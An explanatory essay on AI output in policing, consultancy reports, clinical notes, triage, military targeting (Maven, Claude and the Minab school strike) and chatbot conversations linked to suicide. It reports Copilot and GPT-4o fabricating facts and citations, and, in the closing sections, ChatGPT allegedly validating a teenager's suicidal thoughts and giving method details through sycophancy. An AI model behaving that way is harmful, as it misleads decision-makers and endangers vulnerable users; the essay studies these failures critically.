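In a letter to Parliament, Guildford (2026), then the chief constable, described how the error began. On 5 September the force's intelligence manager asked Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, about Maccabi's last match in the UK. Copilot returned a match against West Ham United that never took place. The manager emailed the results that day to the silver commander, who runs the tactical side of an operation, and the match went into the commander's plan. On 17 September the manager also told the gold group, which sets strategy,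 about the match at its first meeting. Anyone who received the claim could have checked it against a list of fixtures.

The police did not mention the fabricated match to the advisory group before the ban, but other AI-generated claims probably reached it. On 9 October the group's chair asked the police for a clearer reason to exclude the supporters. The gold commander replied the next day with a letter describing violence around Maccabi's 2024 match against Ajax in Amsterdam, with people "thrown into the river" and disorder aimed at Muslim communities. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concludes that some of the letter's information came from an AI search, but does not specify which. Dutch police told inspectors that the only person thrown into the water was a Maccabi supporter.

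After ministers criticised the ban, the group met again on 24 October for what its chair called "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". This time the police submitted a written report, which included the West Ham match. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026), then the chief inspector of constabulary, listed eight inaccuracies in the report but traced only one of them, the match, to Copilot. The Home Affairs Committee, which saw confidential evidence, thought AI had also supplied part of the false account of Amsterdam.

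The invented match can't have persuaded the group to impose the ban, because the group had already imposed it. The claims in the letter of 10 October could have contributed, although the police also had real intelligence about protests and about local people planning to arm themselves against the visitors. Cooke blamed confirmation bias, saying that the force overstated the danger from Maccabi's supporters because it already believed they were dangerous. He found this bias in claims that had nothing to do with AI, such as the number of Dutch officers deployed, so the ban could plausibly have happened without Copilot. In August 2026 the IOPC, the police misconduct watchdog, said the 24 October report had "underpinned the decision" to ban the supporters, but that does not fit the dates in the other documents.

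Several checks failed. Some of the material in the report had not gone through the force's intelligence unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence for the operation took no part in writing the report. The advisory group accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more. In the committee's view, it then failed to challenge the new evidence, even though much of what happened in Amsterdam was on public record.

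The force's leaders also didn't know that their staff were using AI. Guildford told MPs on 6 January that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. He learned three days later that this was wrong. The committee saw evidence that nobody had authorised the use of Copilot. Relins and Birks note that general-purpose AI spreads through public services as much because staff pick it up themselves as because managers introduce it, so it may never go through an approval process for new software.

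The force later paused its use of Copilot, according to The JC. By August the IOPC was investigating Guildford, three officers and a member of staff for allegedly taking inaccurate information from AI searches and doing nothing to keep it out of briefings. There are no findings against any of them yet.

The false claims caused no physical harm. But the ban kept Maccabi supporters out of a public event, partly because of an exaggerated account of their behaviour, and the committee found that the affair had damaged the force's relations with Birmingham's Jewish community. UK Parliament noted that Maccabi declined a ticket allocation, so it is uncertain how many supporters would have come without the ban.

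Another officer used Copilot to write a document meant to influence the prison sentence in a case of grievous bodily harm. The officer uploaded a transcript of interviews with the mother and asked for a victim personal statement, in which a victim or relative describes the effects of a crime. According to Bot Mutiny, the prompt asked for the highest sentence and a text that would make a judge "weep". The offender received four years. The Court of Appeal refused his application to challenge the sentence but said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. A judge is unlikely to detect such a statement, because a description of grief can't be looked up the way a precedent can.

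### A report to the Australian government

In 2025 Australia's employment department published a report that cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. The department had commissioned the report from the consultancy Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to examine its system for penalising jobseekers who don't meet the conditions of their benefits. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the nonexistent works.

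The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that Deloitte would repay the final instalment of its fee. A corrected version of Deloitte's report disclosed that the consultants had used a GPT-4o model. Deloitte's reviewers and the department's officials both had the chance to check the references before publication, but an outside reader found the errors.

The department said the corrections left the report's findings and recommendations unchanged. If so, the loss was mostly money and credibility. No jobseeker is known to have lost a payment because of the false references. Still, a reader who can't trust a report's sources has less reason to trust its conclusions, which in this case concerned people's income.

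### Medical notes that nobody edits

Many doctors now use AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the note for the patient's file. The doctor is supposed to correct the draft before signing it. If the doctor misses an error, it may mislead the next doctor, who wasn't at the consultation.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. The physicians assessed 356 of the drafts and found invented content in 11.5% and omissions in 18%. In 19 drafts, or 5.3%, they judged that an error would pose a serious or imminent risk to the patient if nobody corrected it. Drafts wrongly told one patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain and stated that another had diabetes. If the sample was typical, the scribe produced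 about 400 drafts with an error this serious in two months.

The physicians caught those errors in the drafts. It is unknown how many errors remained in signed notes. One hint is that the physicians left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited, according to the vendor's data. Many of these may have needed no editing, since two-thirds of the assessed drafts raised no concerns. But the average share of words edited ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% between physicians, which is hard to explain by differences in the drafts alone. The participants were also volunteers who knew that the hospital was studying quality, so they may have read more carefully than most doctors would.

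A similar argument followed the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), which examined, among other things, AI scribes the province had evaluated for its doctors. The minister responsible replied that the scribes' fabrications had occurred in testing and not in appointments, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), objected that the audit concerned scribes from 2024 and that "every serious deployment assumes clinician review". Falk is right that the products have improved since 2024, but his point about review is weaker, because the Davis figures suggest that some clinicians change very little. When the auditor general, Shelley Spence, visited her own doctor and the doctor used a scribe, she asked the doctor to look at the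 transcript afterwards.

Newer studies still find errors. *One note in three (2026)* is a census of notes from three AI scribes already in use. It sorted 618 findings of error into 17 types, though some findings describe the same mistake.

Doctors make mistakes in their own notes too, so AI notes should be compared with notes doctors write without AI. The evidence from such comparisons conflicts. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) rated AI notes about as highly as physicians' notes overall. The AI notes were more thorough and better organised, but more prone to fabrication. In a comparison reported by The Hospitalist, three people and 11 AI scribes wrote notes on consultations with actors, and the AI scribes scored worse on all ten measures of quality, including thoroughness. Background noise and masks widened the gap. A hospital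 can't assume that results from a quiet room, or from another product, will hold in its own clinics.

### Triage without a clinician

A patient who asks a chatbot how urgently to seek care has no doctor to correct the answer. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York published a safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health in February, which Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls the first independent one.

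The researchers tested the chatbot on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations (960 in all), and compared its answers with the level of urgency that three physicians had assigned. According to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, the chatbot handled the middle levels well but understated the urgency of 52% of true emergencies and overstated that of 65% of non-urgent cases. Overstating urgency mostly wastes time and money, but understating it can kill someone who waits a day or two for care they need at once.

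Neither figure is the share of all conversations that go wrong, because most people who ask about a symptom are not having an emergency. The cases were also written descriptions, so no patient came to harm, and real users might ask follow-up questions or go to hospital anyway. Bad advice to wait could do great harm to someone who was about to call an ambulance, but none to someone who would have stayed at home without the chatbot.

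### When the AI checks the clinician

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a study in Nairobi in which AI checked clinicians' work. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues tested a tool called AI Consult at 15 clinics run by Penda Health, in partnership with OpenAI (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 2025). A clinician examined the patient and recorded a diagnosis and treatment as usual. A language model read the record in the background and showed green for no concerns, yellow for a minor concern and red for a serious one. The clinician had to look at a red warning but could reject it.

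The study covered 39,849 patient visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. In a sample of records reviewed by independent physicians, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The researchers estimated that, at Penda, the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000.

This arrangement avoids much of the [trouble that reviewers have with AI drafts](#) because the clinician thinks about the case before the model comments on it. If the model misses a mistake, the patient is no worse off than before. A false alarm can harm the patient if it persuades the clinician to abandon a correct decision, but that takes more than inattention, whereas inattention is enough to let a scribe's fabrication into the file.

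The result has limits. OpenAI helped run the study and had an interest in its success. The reviewing physicians worked from written records, so better record-keeping could account for some of the apparent improvement in care. Patients did not report a clear benefit from the reduction in errors. In the AI group, 3.8% later said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda's managers also coached clinicians and tracked how they responded to warnings, and the researchers considered this support necessary for the results.

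## Military targets recommended by AI and approved by people

In the United States armed forces, software gathers and sorts information for targeting and a person approves the result, much as a doctor approves a note drafted by software. An officer can't undo a strike on a faulty target the way a doctor can correct a faulty note at the patient's next visit. The forces' main decision-support system for targeting is the Maven Smart System, which includes a large language model.

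### How Maven turns records into targets

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Google worked on it but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the software that came out of the project.

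In 2024 the version of Maven at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, collected data from 179 sources, including satellites, drones and radar. Image-recognition software draws yellow boxes around possible targets in the video, and analysts confirm or reject the labels. Other targets come from lists that analysts compiled long before any war. Maven shows all of this on one map, along with the positions of friendly forces. When a user selects a target, the software lists the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, ranked by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects in the same program.

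None of those steps needs generative AI. The generative part is a language model, so far Anthropic's Claude. Users can ask it questions in ordinary language and have it work through documents, look for patterns across thousands of detections, and help develop courses of action. A defence official told MIT Technology Review that generative AI could rank a list of targets for people to vet (article reposted by Infotechzy, 2026).

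Accounts differ on how close Claude comes to choosing targets. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reports that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. A source told The Independent that Claude helps staff understand large numbers of intelligence reports, and that people decide what to strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. All three could be right if "suggesting" means ranking or summarising entries already on a list, but the military has not published enough detail to show whether it does.

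The officer who approves a strike can therefore receive a nearly finished recommendation, with a marked point on a map, a ranked set of ways to attack, and perhaps a written summary. With Maven's older interface, users had to inspect and interpret the data on the map themselves. The article that Infotechzy reposted describes generative output as "easier to access but harder to verify". The official said the models were shortening the targeting process, but gave no detail when asked how much time they save if people must double-check the output.

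Maven saves labour. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a celebrated cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000, so each person was responsible for about a hundred times as much of the work. CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour, but its figures cover speed and staffing, not accuracy. Air Force Times cites 2024 accuracy figures of about 60% for Maven and 84% for human analysts, though the software has changed a good deal since.

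### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Airwars, an organisation that records civilian casualties, identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. Iranian officials had first put the number of children killed at 168, Reuters (2026) reported in March.

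The school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had hit the school building directly, along with 12 other structures in the compound. The missiles apparently hit what the military had aimed at, so the mistake was in the choice of target.

The school building had once been part of the base. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that walls and separate entrances cut it off from the base by 2017, and that a 2018 satellite image showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. American databases still listed the site as military. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that had no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and The Decoder reports that its automated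 replacement is years behind schedule.

Human Rights Watch, citing The New York Times, notes that Centcom officers created the strike coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The agency had long paid more attention to Iran's missiles than to its navy, which may explain why nobody updated the data. People could have identified the school without classified information, because it had its own website and appeared in Iranian business listings.

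Bloomberg reported in September 2026, citing officials involved in an internal Pentagon review, that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Pentagon policy requires a person to select targets (Defense One, 2026), and no source suggests that Maven launched the missiles by itself. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon has not disclosed who approved the target, how long that person looked at it or what was on the screen.

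The military had also removed most of the people whose job was to look for civilians near a target. In 2022 it had launched a programme to reduce civilian harm, which included mapping where civilians were before an attack. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. At Centcom, the civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one, and none of these specialists reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The Pentagon's central office for civilian protection went from 40 staff to nine, and officials told The Intercept (2026) that those who remain may not investigate the attack.

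The Pentagon had not published its own findings by 23 October. It gave the inquiry to a general from outside Centcom. Lawmakers say the general submitted a first version in April and Centcom has held it since, Egypt Independent reports. In May the head of Centcom, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the release of the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

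The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump told reporters that he had not read the Pentagon's report and added, "I don't think it was us", according to the Associated Press (2026). Cooper went a little further when he testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

### Whether people or software were at fault

*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) lists the compounding failures that Bloomberg's sources described: outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Erfan's newsletter is partisan, and its headline overstates the case against AI, but it gives more of Bloomberg's details. Maven had cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some Centcom staff reportedly expected it to flag old or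 inconsistent intelligence about Minab, and it didn't. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

Other sources blamed people. For *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published on the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2026) spoke to former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab base was a deliberate target, meaning that analysts chose it in advance. The base had probably been on a list that the United States compiled over decades and military lawyers scrutinise. People would have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they could have asked for software to compare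 old and new satellite images pixel by pixel, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

Albergotti's report, published in March before the details of the review leaked, was wrong on one point. One analyst had noticed the changes and recorded them in the wrong place, whereas the report said that analysts had missed the school or failed to enter it in the database. The two accounts are otherwise compatible, and both start with a false record that people had failed to correct. Bloomberg's sources add that staff trusted Maven to catch such mistakes, which would have made them less likely to check for themselves.

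A third account, from three sources who spoke to CNN, is harder to reconcile with Bloomberg's. They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that, according to these sources, bypassing the warnings contributed directly to the strike. If this account is correct, either the warnings came from a program other than Maven, or some staff expected an alert that their superiors had decided to ignore. The unpublished review may clarify which explanation is right.

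The base would quite possibly have been a target without Maven. It was a known military site, Trump had made Iran's navy a top priority, and the database error predated the language model by years. But the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven. With a shorter list, staff would have had more time to check each target, or might have postponed the strike on the base. More time would not have guaranteed a correct decision. In Syria in the mid-2010s, before the military had Maven, some of its target data was 10 or 20 years old.

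It is also unknown whether generative AI affected this target. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that investigators examined whether AI models were to blame, and that officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause. If Claude summarised the file on the base, it could have passed on the false classification without fabricating anything. It could also have left out the age of the satellite images, as the models in Shin's radiology test left out a second finding. Or Maven's recommendation may have come from conventional software that ranked an existing list. The Minab case is therefore much better evidence about human approval than about language models.

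Whatever the model did, human approval failed, and a better officer might have failed too, because the record was wrong, the correction was in a database that targeting staff didn't use, and the specialists had gone. The military has a procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, called target vetting, but it is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Centcom started vetting these targets. A rule making vetting compulsory would be modest and would have a fair chance of catching such an error, provided that the vetters saw recent images.

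### The case for a moratorium

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks, argues that AI targeting undermines the laws of war even when a person approves each strike.

The laws of war require attackers to verify that a target is military, to limit harm to civilians and to avoid weapons whose effects they can't control. They can meet these requirements only if they know how their tools will behave. Human Rights Watch says that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it, so they are testing it in combat. Simulations and trials show only part of how systems will behave when engineers can't fully explain their workings, and data from one war may not predict how they will behave in the next. Withdrawing a faulty system afterwards doesn't help the people it has already harmed. The Brennan Center, a legal policy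 institute in New York, adds that the Pentagon has sharply cut its efforts to test major weapons systems and assess risks to civilians.

Testing could have prevented what happened in Minab only if testers had thought to give Maven outdated records, and then checked whether the software flagged them and whether staff wrongly assumed that it did. A trial with accurate records could have gone perfectly and revealed neither.

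Human Rights Watch also objects to the speed of AI-assisted targeting. The law requires attackers to take every feasible precaution, and what is feasible depends on the circumstances. Soldiers under fire, for example, can't wait for a new satellite image. But a military that adopts AI to attack faster creates its own shortage of time, and Human Rights Watch argues that it can't use that shortage as an excuse for taking fewer precautions. Other armies also want to attack faster. In 2025 British forces in Estonia tested ASGARD, a prototype that its backers said could cut targeting from hours or days to minutes.

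Commanders could reasonably argue that speed matters when striking mobile missile launchers, because an enemy who survives the first day can hide them and fire back. That argument is weak for the building in Minab, which had stood in the same place for years. Nothing about the building itself would have prevented the military from checking it a week before the war.

The third argument is that AI weakens the judgement the law depends on. An officer has to decide whether a person or building is a lawful target and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Both decisions require judgement, not just calculation, and Human Rights Watch fears that officers will treat a statistical output as if it settled them. If officers can't see how the software reached its conclusion, they apply the law to a description of the situation that they can't check. The experiments on automation bias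 with doctors and recruiters support the claim that people defer to such output, although none involved officers choosing targets.

Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of more than 300 organisations, want governments to stop basing targeting decisions on any AI system, including generative AI, until certain safeguards are in place. Systems would have to be predictable and explainable, use reliable and lawfully gathered data, and work at a speed and scale that people can follow. Governments would also have to ensure that life-and-death decisions are not automated in practice, even if a person formally approves them. Human Rights Watch also asks states to disclose immediately what role AI plays in their use of force.

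The main appeal of a moratorium is that it would slow targeting down. It would not correct a database from the 1980s, and analysts working by hand could make the same mistake with the same entry. Its effect would also depend on how the phrase "as the basis for" is interpreted. A ban on software that proposes targets need not cover software used to find reasons to remove them, but the proposal doesn't explicitly make this distinction.

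*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article from the website Foreign Policy In Focus, argues for a narrower rule that would require an automatic pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. No such rule existed when missiles hit the school in Minab. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, so a fault that contributed to one strike could have affected many others. A pause would have come too late for the children at the school, but it would have given investigators time to check the remaining targets for similar errors.

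### AI as a check on targets

The best argument for military AI is that it might have prevented the strike. Software can compare thousands of satellite images with older ones, and an internet search would have found the school. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could automatically check targets against services such as Google Maps and flag doubtful ones for people to review. AI used this way would resemble the tool in the Nairobi clinics, which commented only after a clinician had made a decision.

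The military has moved in that direction. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), summarising another Bloomberg report, describes dozens of changes that Centcom, the Pentagon and Palantir have made to Maven since February. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff also use more public information and follow stricter procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

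These changes are sensible, and they weaken the claim that AI can only make targeting more dangerous. But the military has published no figures on how many errors the new checks find or miss. Maven still can't correct the official database, so the same false entry could reappear in a later search. Warnings also help only if people act on them, and CNN's sources say that officials bypassed warnings before the Minab strike. Relying on the checks could create another danger, because some staff already believed that Maven would catch outdated intelligence when it couldn't, and they now have more reason to believe it.

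Pentagon officials stress that commanders still decide. In March, Cooper wrote that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", a statement quoted at the start of *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). He added that AI could cut processes from hours or days to seconds, but he didn't say how the person making the final decision would keep up. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and Project Maven's founding director, warned in Albergotti's article of "short-circuiting critical human review" and told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

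### Civilian deaths in Somalia

One disputed strike can't show whether AI targeting harms more or fewer civilians overall. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation that Airwars and The Intercept published in November, examined this question in an older war, in Somalia. American forces there received Maven in December 2017, after its developers had trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. The investigation found that civilian harm rose with the introduction of AI and that there was no evidence for the claim that AI had made targeting more accurate.

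The study relies on civilian-harm records from before and after Maven's arrival. According to The Intercept (2020), Airwars builds its Somalia database from military statements, news reports, videos, social media posts and internal documents that journalists obtained through freedom of information requests. With these sources, Airwars can find deaths that the military never acknowledged. But it is often hard to tell who carried out a strike, according to Hiiraan Online. Researchers who include doubtful cases may blame the United States for attacks by others, while those who exclude them may miss covert American strikes.

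A more serious problem is that the use of AI in individual strikes remains classified. Nobody outside the military can compare strikes that used Maven with those that didn't, so the study can only compare one period with another. But the United States had already broadened its rules for strikes in Somalia before Maven arrived. The Intercept (2019) reported Amnesty's finding that these rules created the conditions for the deaths of three civilian men on 12 November 2017, the month before Maven's arrival. More strikes under looser rules could have raised the number of civilian deaths without any contribution from AI. The study gives reason to doubt officials who say that AI has made war more precise, because it found no sign of an improvement, but it doesn't establish that AI caused the increase in deaths.

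It also concerns image recognition rather than language models, as does Shabibi's most telling case. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle and the ground commander called in an attack on it. According to the survivor, the three men inside were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two died and the third lost an arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The link to AI is much clearer here than in Minab, because people had missed the vehicle until the software found it. But the software correctly detected a vehicle, so if the survivor's account is true, the mistake was in the human judgement that followed.

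### Anthropic's limits on military use

Companies that build language models can try to limit how armies use them. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, which prohibited using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. When the two sides renegotiated a 2025 contract, the Pentagon demanded the right to "any lawful use" and Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which requires military suppliers to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

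Centcom reportedly used Claude in the attack on Iran only hours after that order because the model was so deeply embedded in its systems (Olson, 2026, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*). Anthropic has challenged the Pentagon's decision in court on grounds including due process and free speech, according to the Brennan Center. CSIS describes the early results as mixed. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply their models for classified networks.

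A democratic argument supports the Pentagon's position, since elected governments and courts, rather than suppliers, normally decide what an army may do. Critics reply that the law permits too much. In her office's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren objects that a standard of all lawful use could allow violations of civil liberties and harm to civilians. She also accuses the Pentagon of using its deals with other companies to pressure Anthropic into giving way.

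The disputed limits would not have protected the school. A strike that a person approves is not fully autonomous, so Anthropic's terms allowed Claude to assist with it. The limit on fully autonomous weapons would have applied if the military had wanted to remove human approval.

### From recommendation to attack without approval

An autonomous weapon selects a target and attacks it without human intervention. Human Rights Watch gives Ukraine's Saker Scout drone and Russia's Lancet, a munition that can circle while it looks for a target, as examples of weapons that use AI for these functions. In Baum and Laux's terms, such a weapon has nobody in the loop. A person may still be able to call off the attack, or may only have set the area and type of target beforehand.

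Policy is part of what separates a system like Maven from such a weapon. Maven already handles everything from detecting a target to ordering the strike, with a person approving the steps. Albergotti found no sign that the military or Palantir wanted to remove people from the process, and reported that language models were far from able to make targeting decisions. But people who know Palantir's plans said the company expects the models' role to grow, possibly to include autonomous targeting decisions. If officers approve targets faster than they can examine them, removing the approval would change less than the official policy suggests.

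Albergotti compares autonomous weapons with self-driving cars, which sometimes cause horrific accidents but have fewer fatal ones than human drivers. By this reasoning, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths if the weapons turned out to make fewer mistakes than soldiers. Albergotti concedes that automation also allows more strikes, which is the main difficulty with the comparison. A weapon that makes half as many mistakes per attack as soldiers do still kills more civilians by mistake if an army uses it for three times as many attacks, assuming that each mistake is equally deadly.

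Human Rights Watch is concerned about human judgement as well as accuracy. The laws of war require the people who plan and decide on an attack to judge the particular situation. Without an approving officer, there may be nobody making that judgement when the weapon fires. Human Rights Watch and other groups therefore want a binding treaty, separate from the moratorium on AI in targeting, that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

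States have so far signed political declarations on military AI, which Human Rights Watch criticises for using "responsibility" in the abstract instead of naming legal duties. Companies' terms of use are no substitute for such duties, because a government that dislikes one supplier's limits can buy from another. A treaty would bind its members whichever model they bought, but a government that expected its enemies to use autonomous weapons would have a strong reason not to join.

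## Chatbot conversations linked to suicide, delusion and violence

An officer who approves a target or a doctor who signs a note can stop software from hurting someone. Nobody is in that position when a person talks to a chatbot alone. The developer employs reviewers who could step in, but they usually see a conversation only after other software has flagged it. Families, the province of British Columbia and nine American states are now suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over what the chatbot wrote to its users and how the company responded to its own warnings.

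### How a long conversation goes wrong

Training on human ratings can make a chatbot agree with its users too readily, a tendency called sycophancy. This does little damage in a conversation about recipes, but it is riskier with a user who thinks strangers are putting thoughts into his head. An agreeable reply supports the belief, and he may then state it more firmly, which gives the model a firmer statement to agree with.

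*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested part of this loop on 1,604 people, using everyday quarrels. Participants who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated those replies as better and were more willing to use the model again. These results suggest that a company can make a chatbot more popular by making it more sycophantic, even though this is worse for its users. Because the experiments concerned quarrels, they are not evidence that a chatbot can cause a delusion.

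BGR's *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Contributed To Their Teenage Son's Suicide* reports that OpenAI undid some changes to ChatGPT's personality in 2025 after people criticized the chatbot as sycophantic. The company later released GPT-5 with a colder manner, then made it warmer because users who preferred the older GPT-4o objected.

Longer conversations add to the danger. A language model computes each reply from the text so far, so after several hundred intimate messages its safety training competes with a long record of acting as a confidant. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its protections may not work as intended in long chats, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide*. Even if the failure rate stayed constant, the risk would grow with the number of messages. If a model independently mishandled 1% of messages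 about suicide, someone who sent 100 would have a 63% chance of getting at least one bad reply.

Developers also run classifiers, programs that score messages for signs of self-harm or violence. When a score passes a threshold, the system can show a helpline number, switch the conversation to a more careful model or send it to a human reviewer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the task to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A lower threshold finds more people in danger but also gives reviewers more false alarms to read.

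### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, first used ChatGPT for homework and gradually began to confide in it. His parents say he told it about his suicidal thoughts in December 2024 and tried to kill himself in March (Fortune (2025)). He died on 11 April 2025, aged 16. In August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco state court.

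The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that ChatGPT validated Adam's suicidal thoughts, gave him detailed information on methods, told him how to hide the evidence of a failed attempt and offered to draft a suicide note (Carrier Management, 2025). ChatGPT sometimes pointed him to crisis services but often didn't. His parents blame the product's design, saying that GPT-4o, the model he used, was built to encourage and validate whatever he expressed.

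According to the complaint, OpenAI's own classifiers flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90% (Tech Policy Press). The parents say the company could have stopped the conversations or sent them to a human reviewer. They add that it already blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*).

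OpenAI denied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had caused the death. In a court filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told it he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it.

The complaint counts 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, but a reply that urges someone to call a helpline also mentions suicide, so the second figure doesn't measure encouragement. OpenAI's count of 100 directions to seek help would not make up for a single reply that explained a method. Adam's history makes it harder to say that he would have lived without ChatGPT, but the safeguards existed for users like him.

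If the complaint is accurate, software flagged 23 messages with near certainty, but no person was in a position to act on them. A rule that such a message must end the conversation or bring in a human within minutes would have been feasible, though nobody can know whether it would have saved him.

A week after the parents sued, OpenAI announced a plan to route conversations that show acute distress to its reasoning models, which it says apply safety guidelines more consistently. It also announced stronger protections for teenagers and an option to add trusted contacts (Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025)). Seven more lawsuits, filed in November on behalf of teenagers and adults, allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative" (MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new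 suits in CA state courts* (2025)).

### More than a million people a week

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so the Australian Psychological Society put the number with signs of suicidal planning or intent at 1.2 million and the number with signs of psychosis or mania at 560,000. The groups overlap, so adding the figures would count some people more than once.

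The company called these estimates preliminary. Its classifiers are designed to find more of the real cases at the expense of some false positives, and they miss people who hide their distress. Because these conversations are so rare, a small change in the definition can change the totals substantially.

Even perfect counts of ChatGPT users in distress would not show that it had harmed anyone, because many people are in distress whether or not they use it. In the US government's yearly survey on drug use and health, about 5% of adults say they seriously considered suicide in the past year. Some of them will tell a chatbot, perhaps because they can't face telling anyone else.

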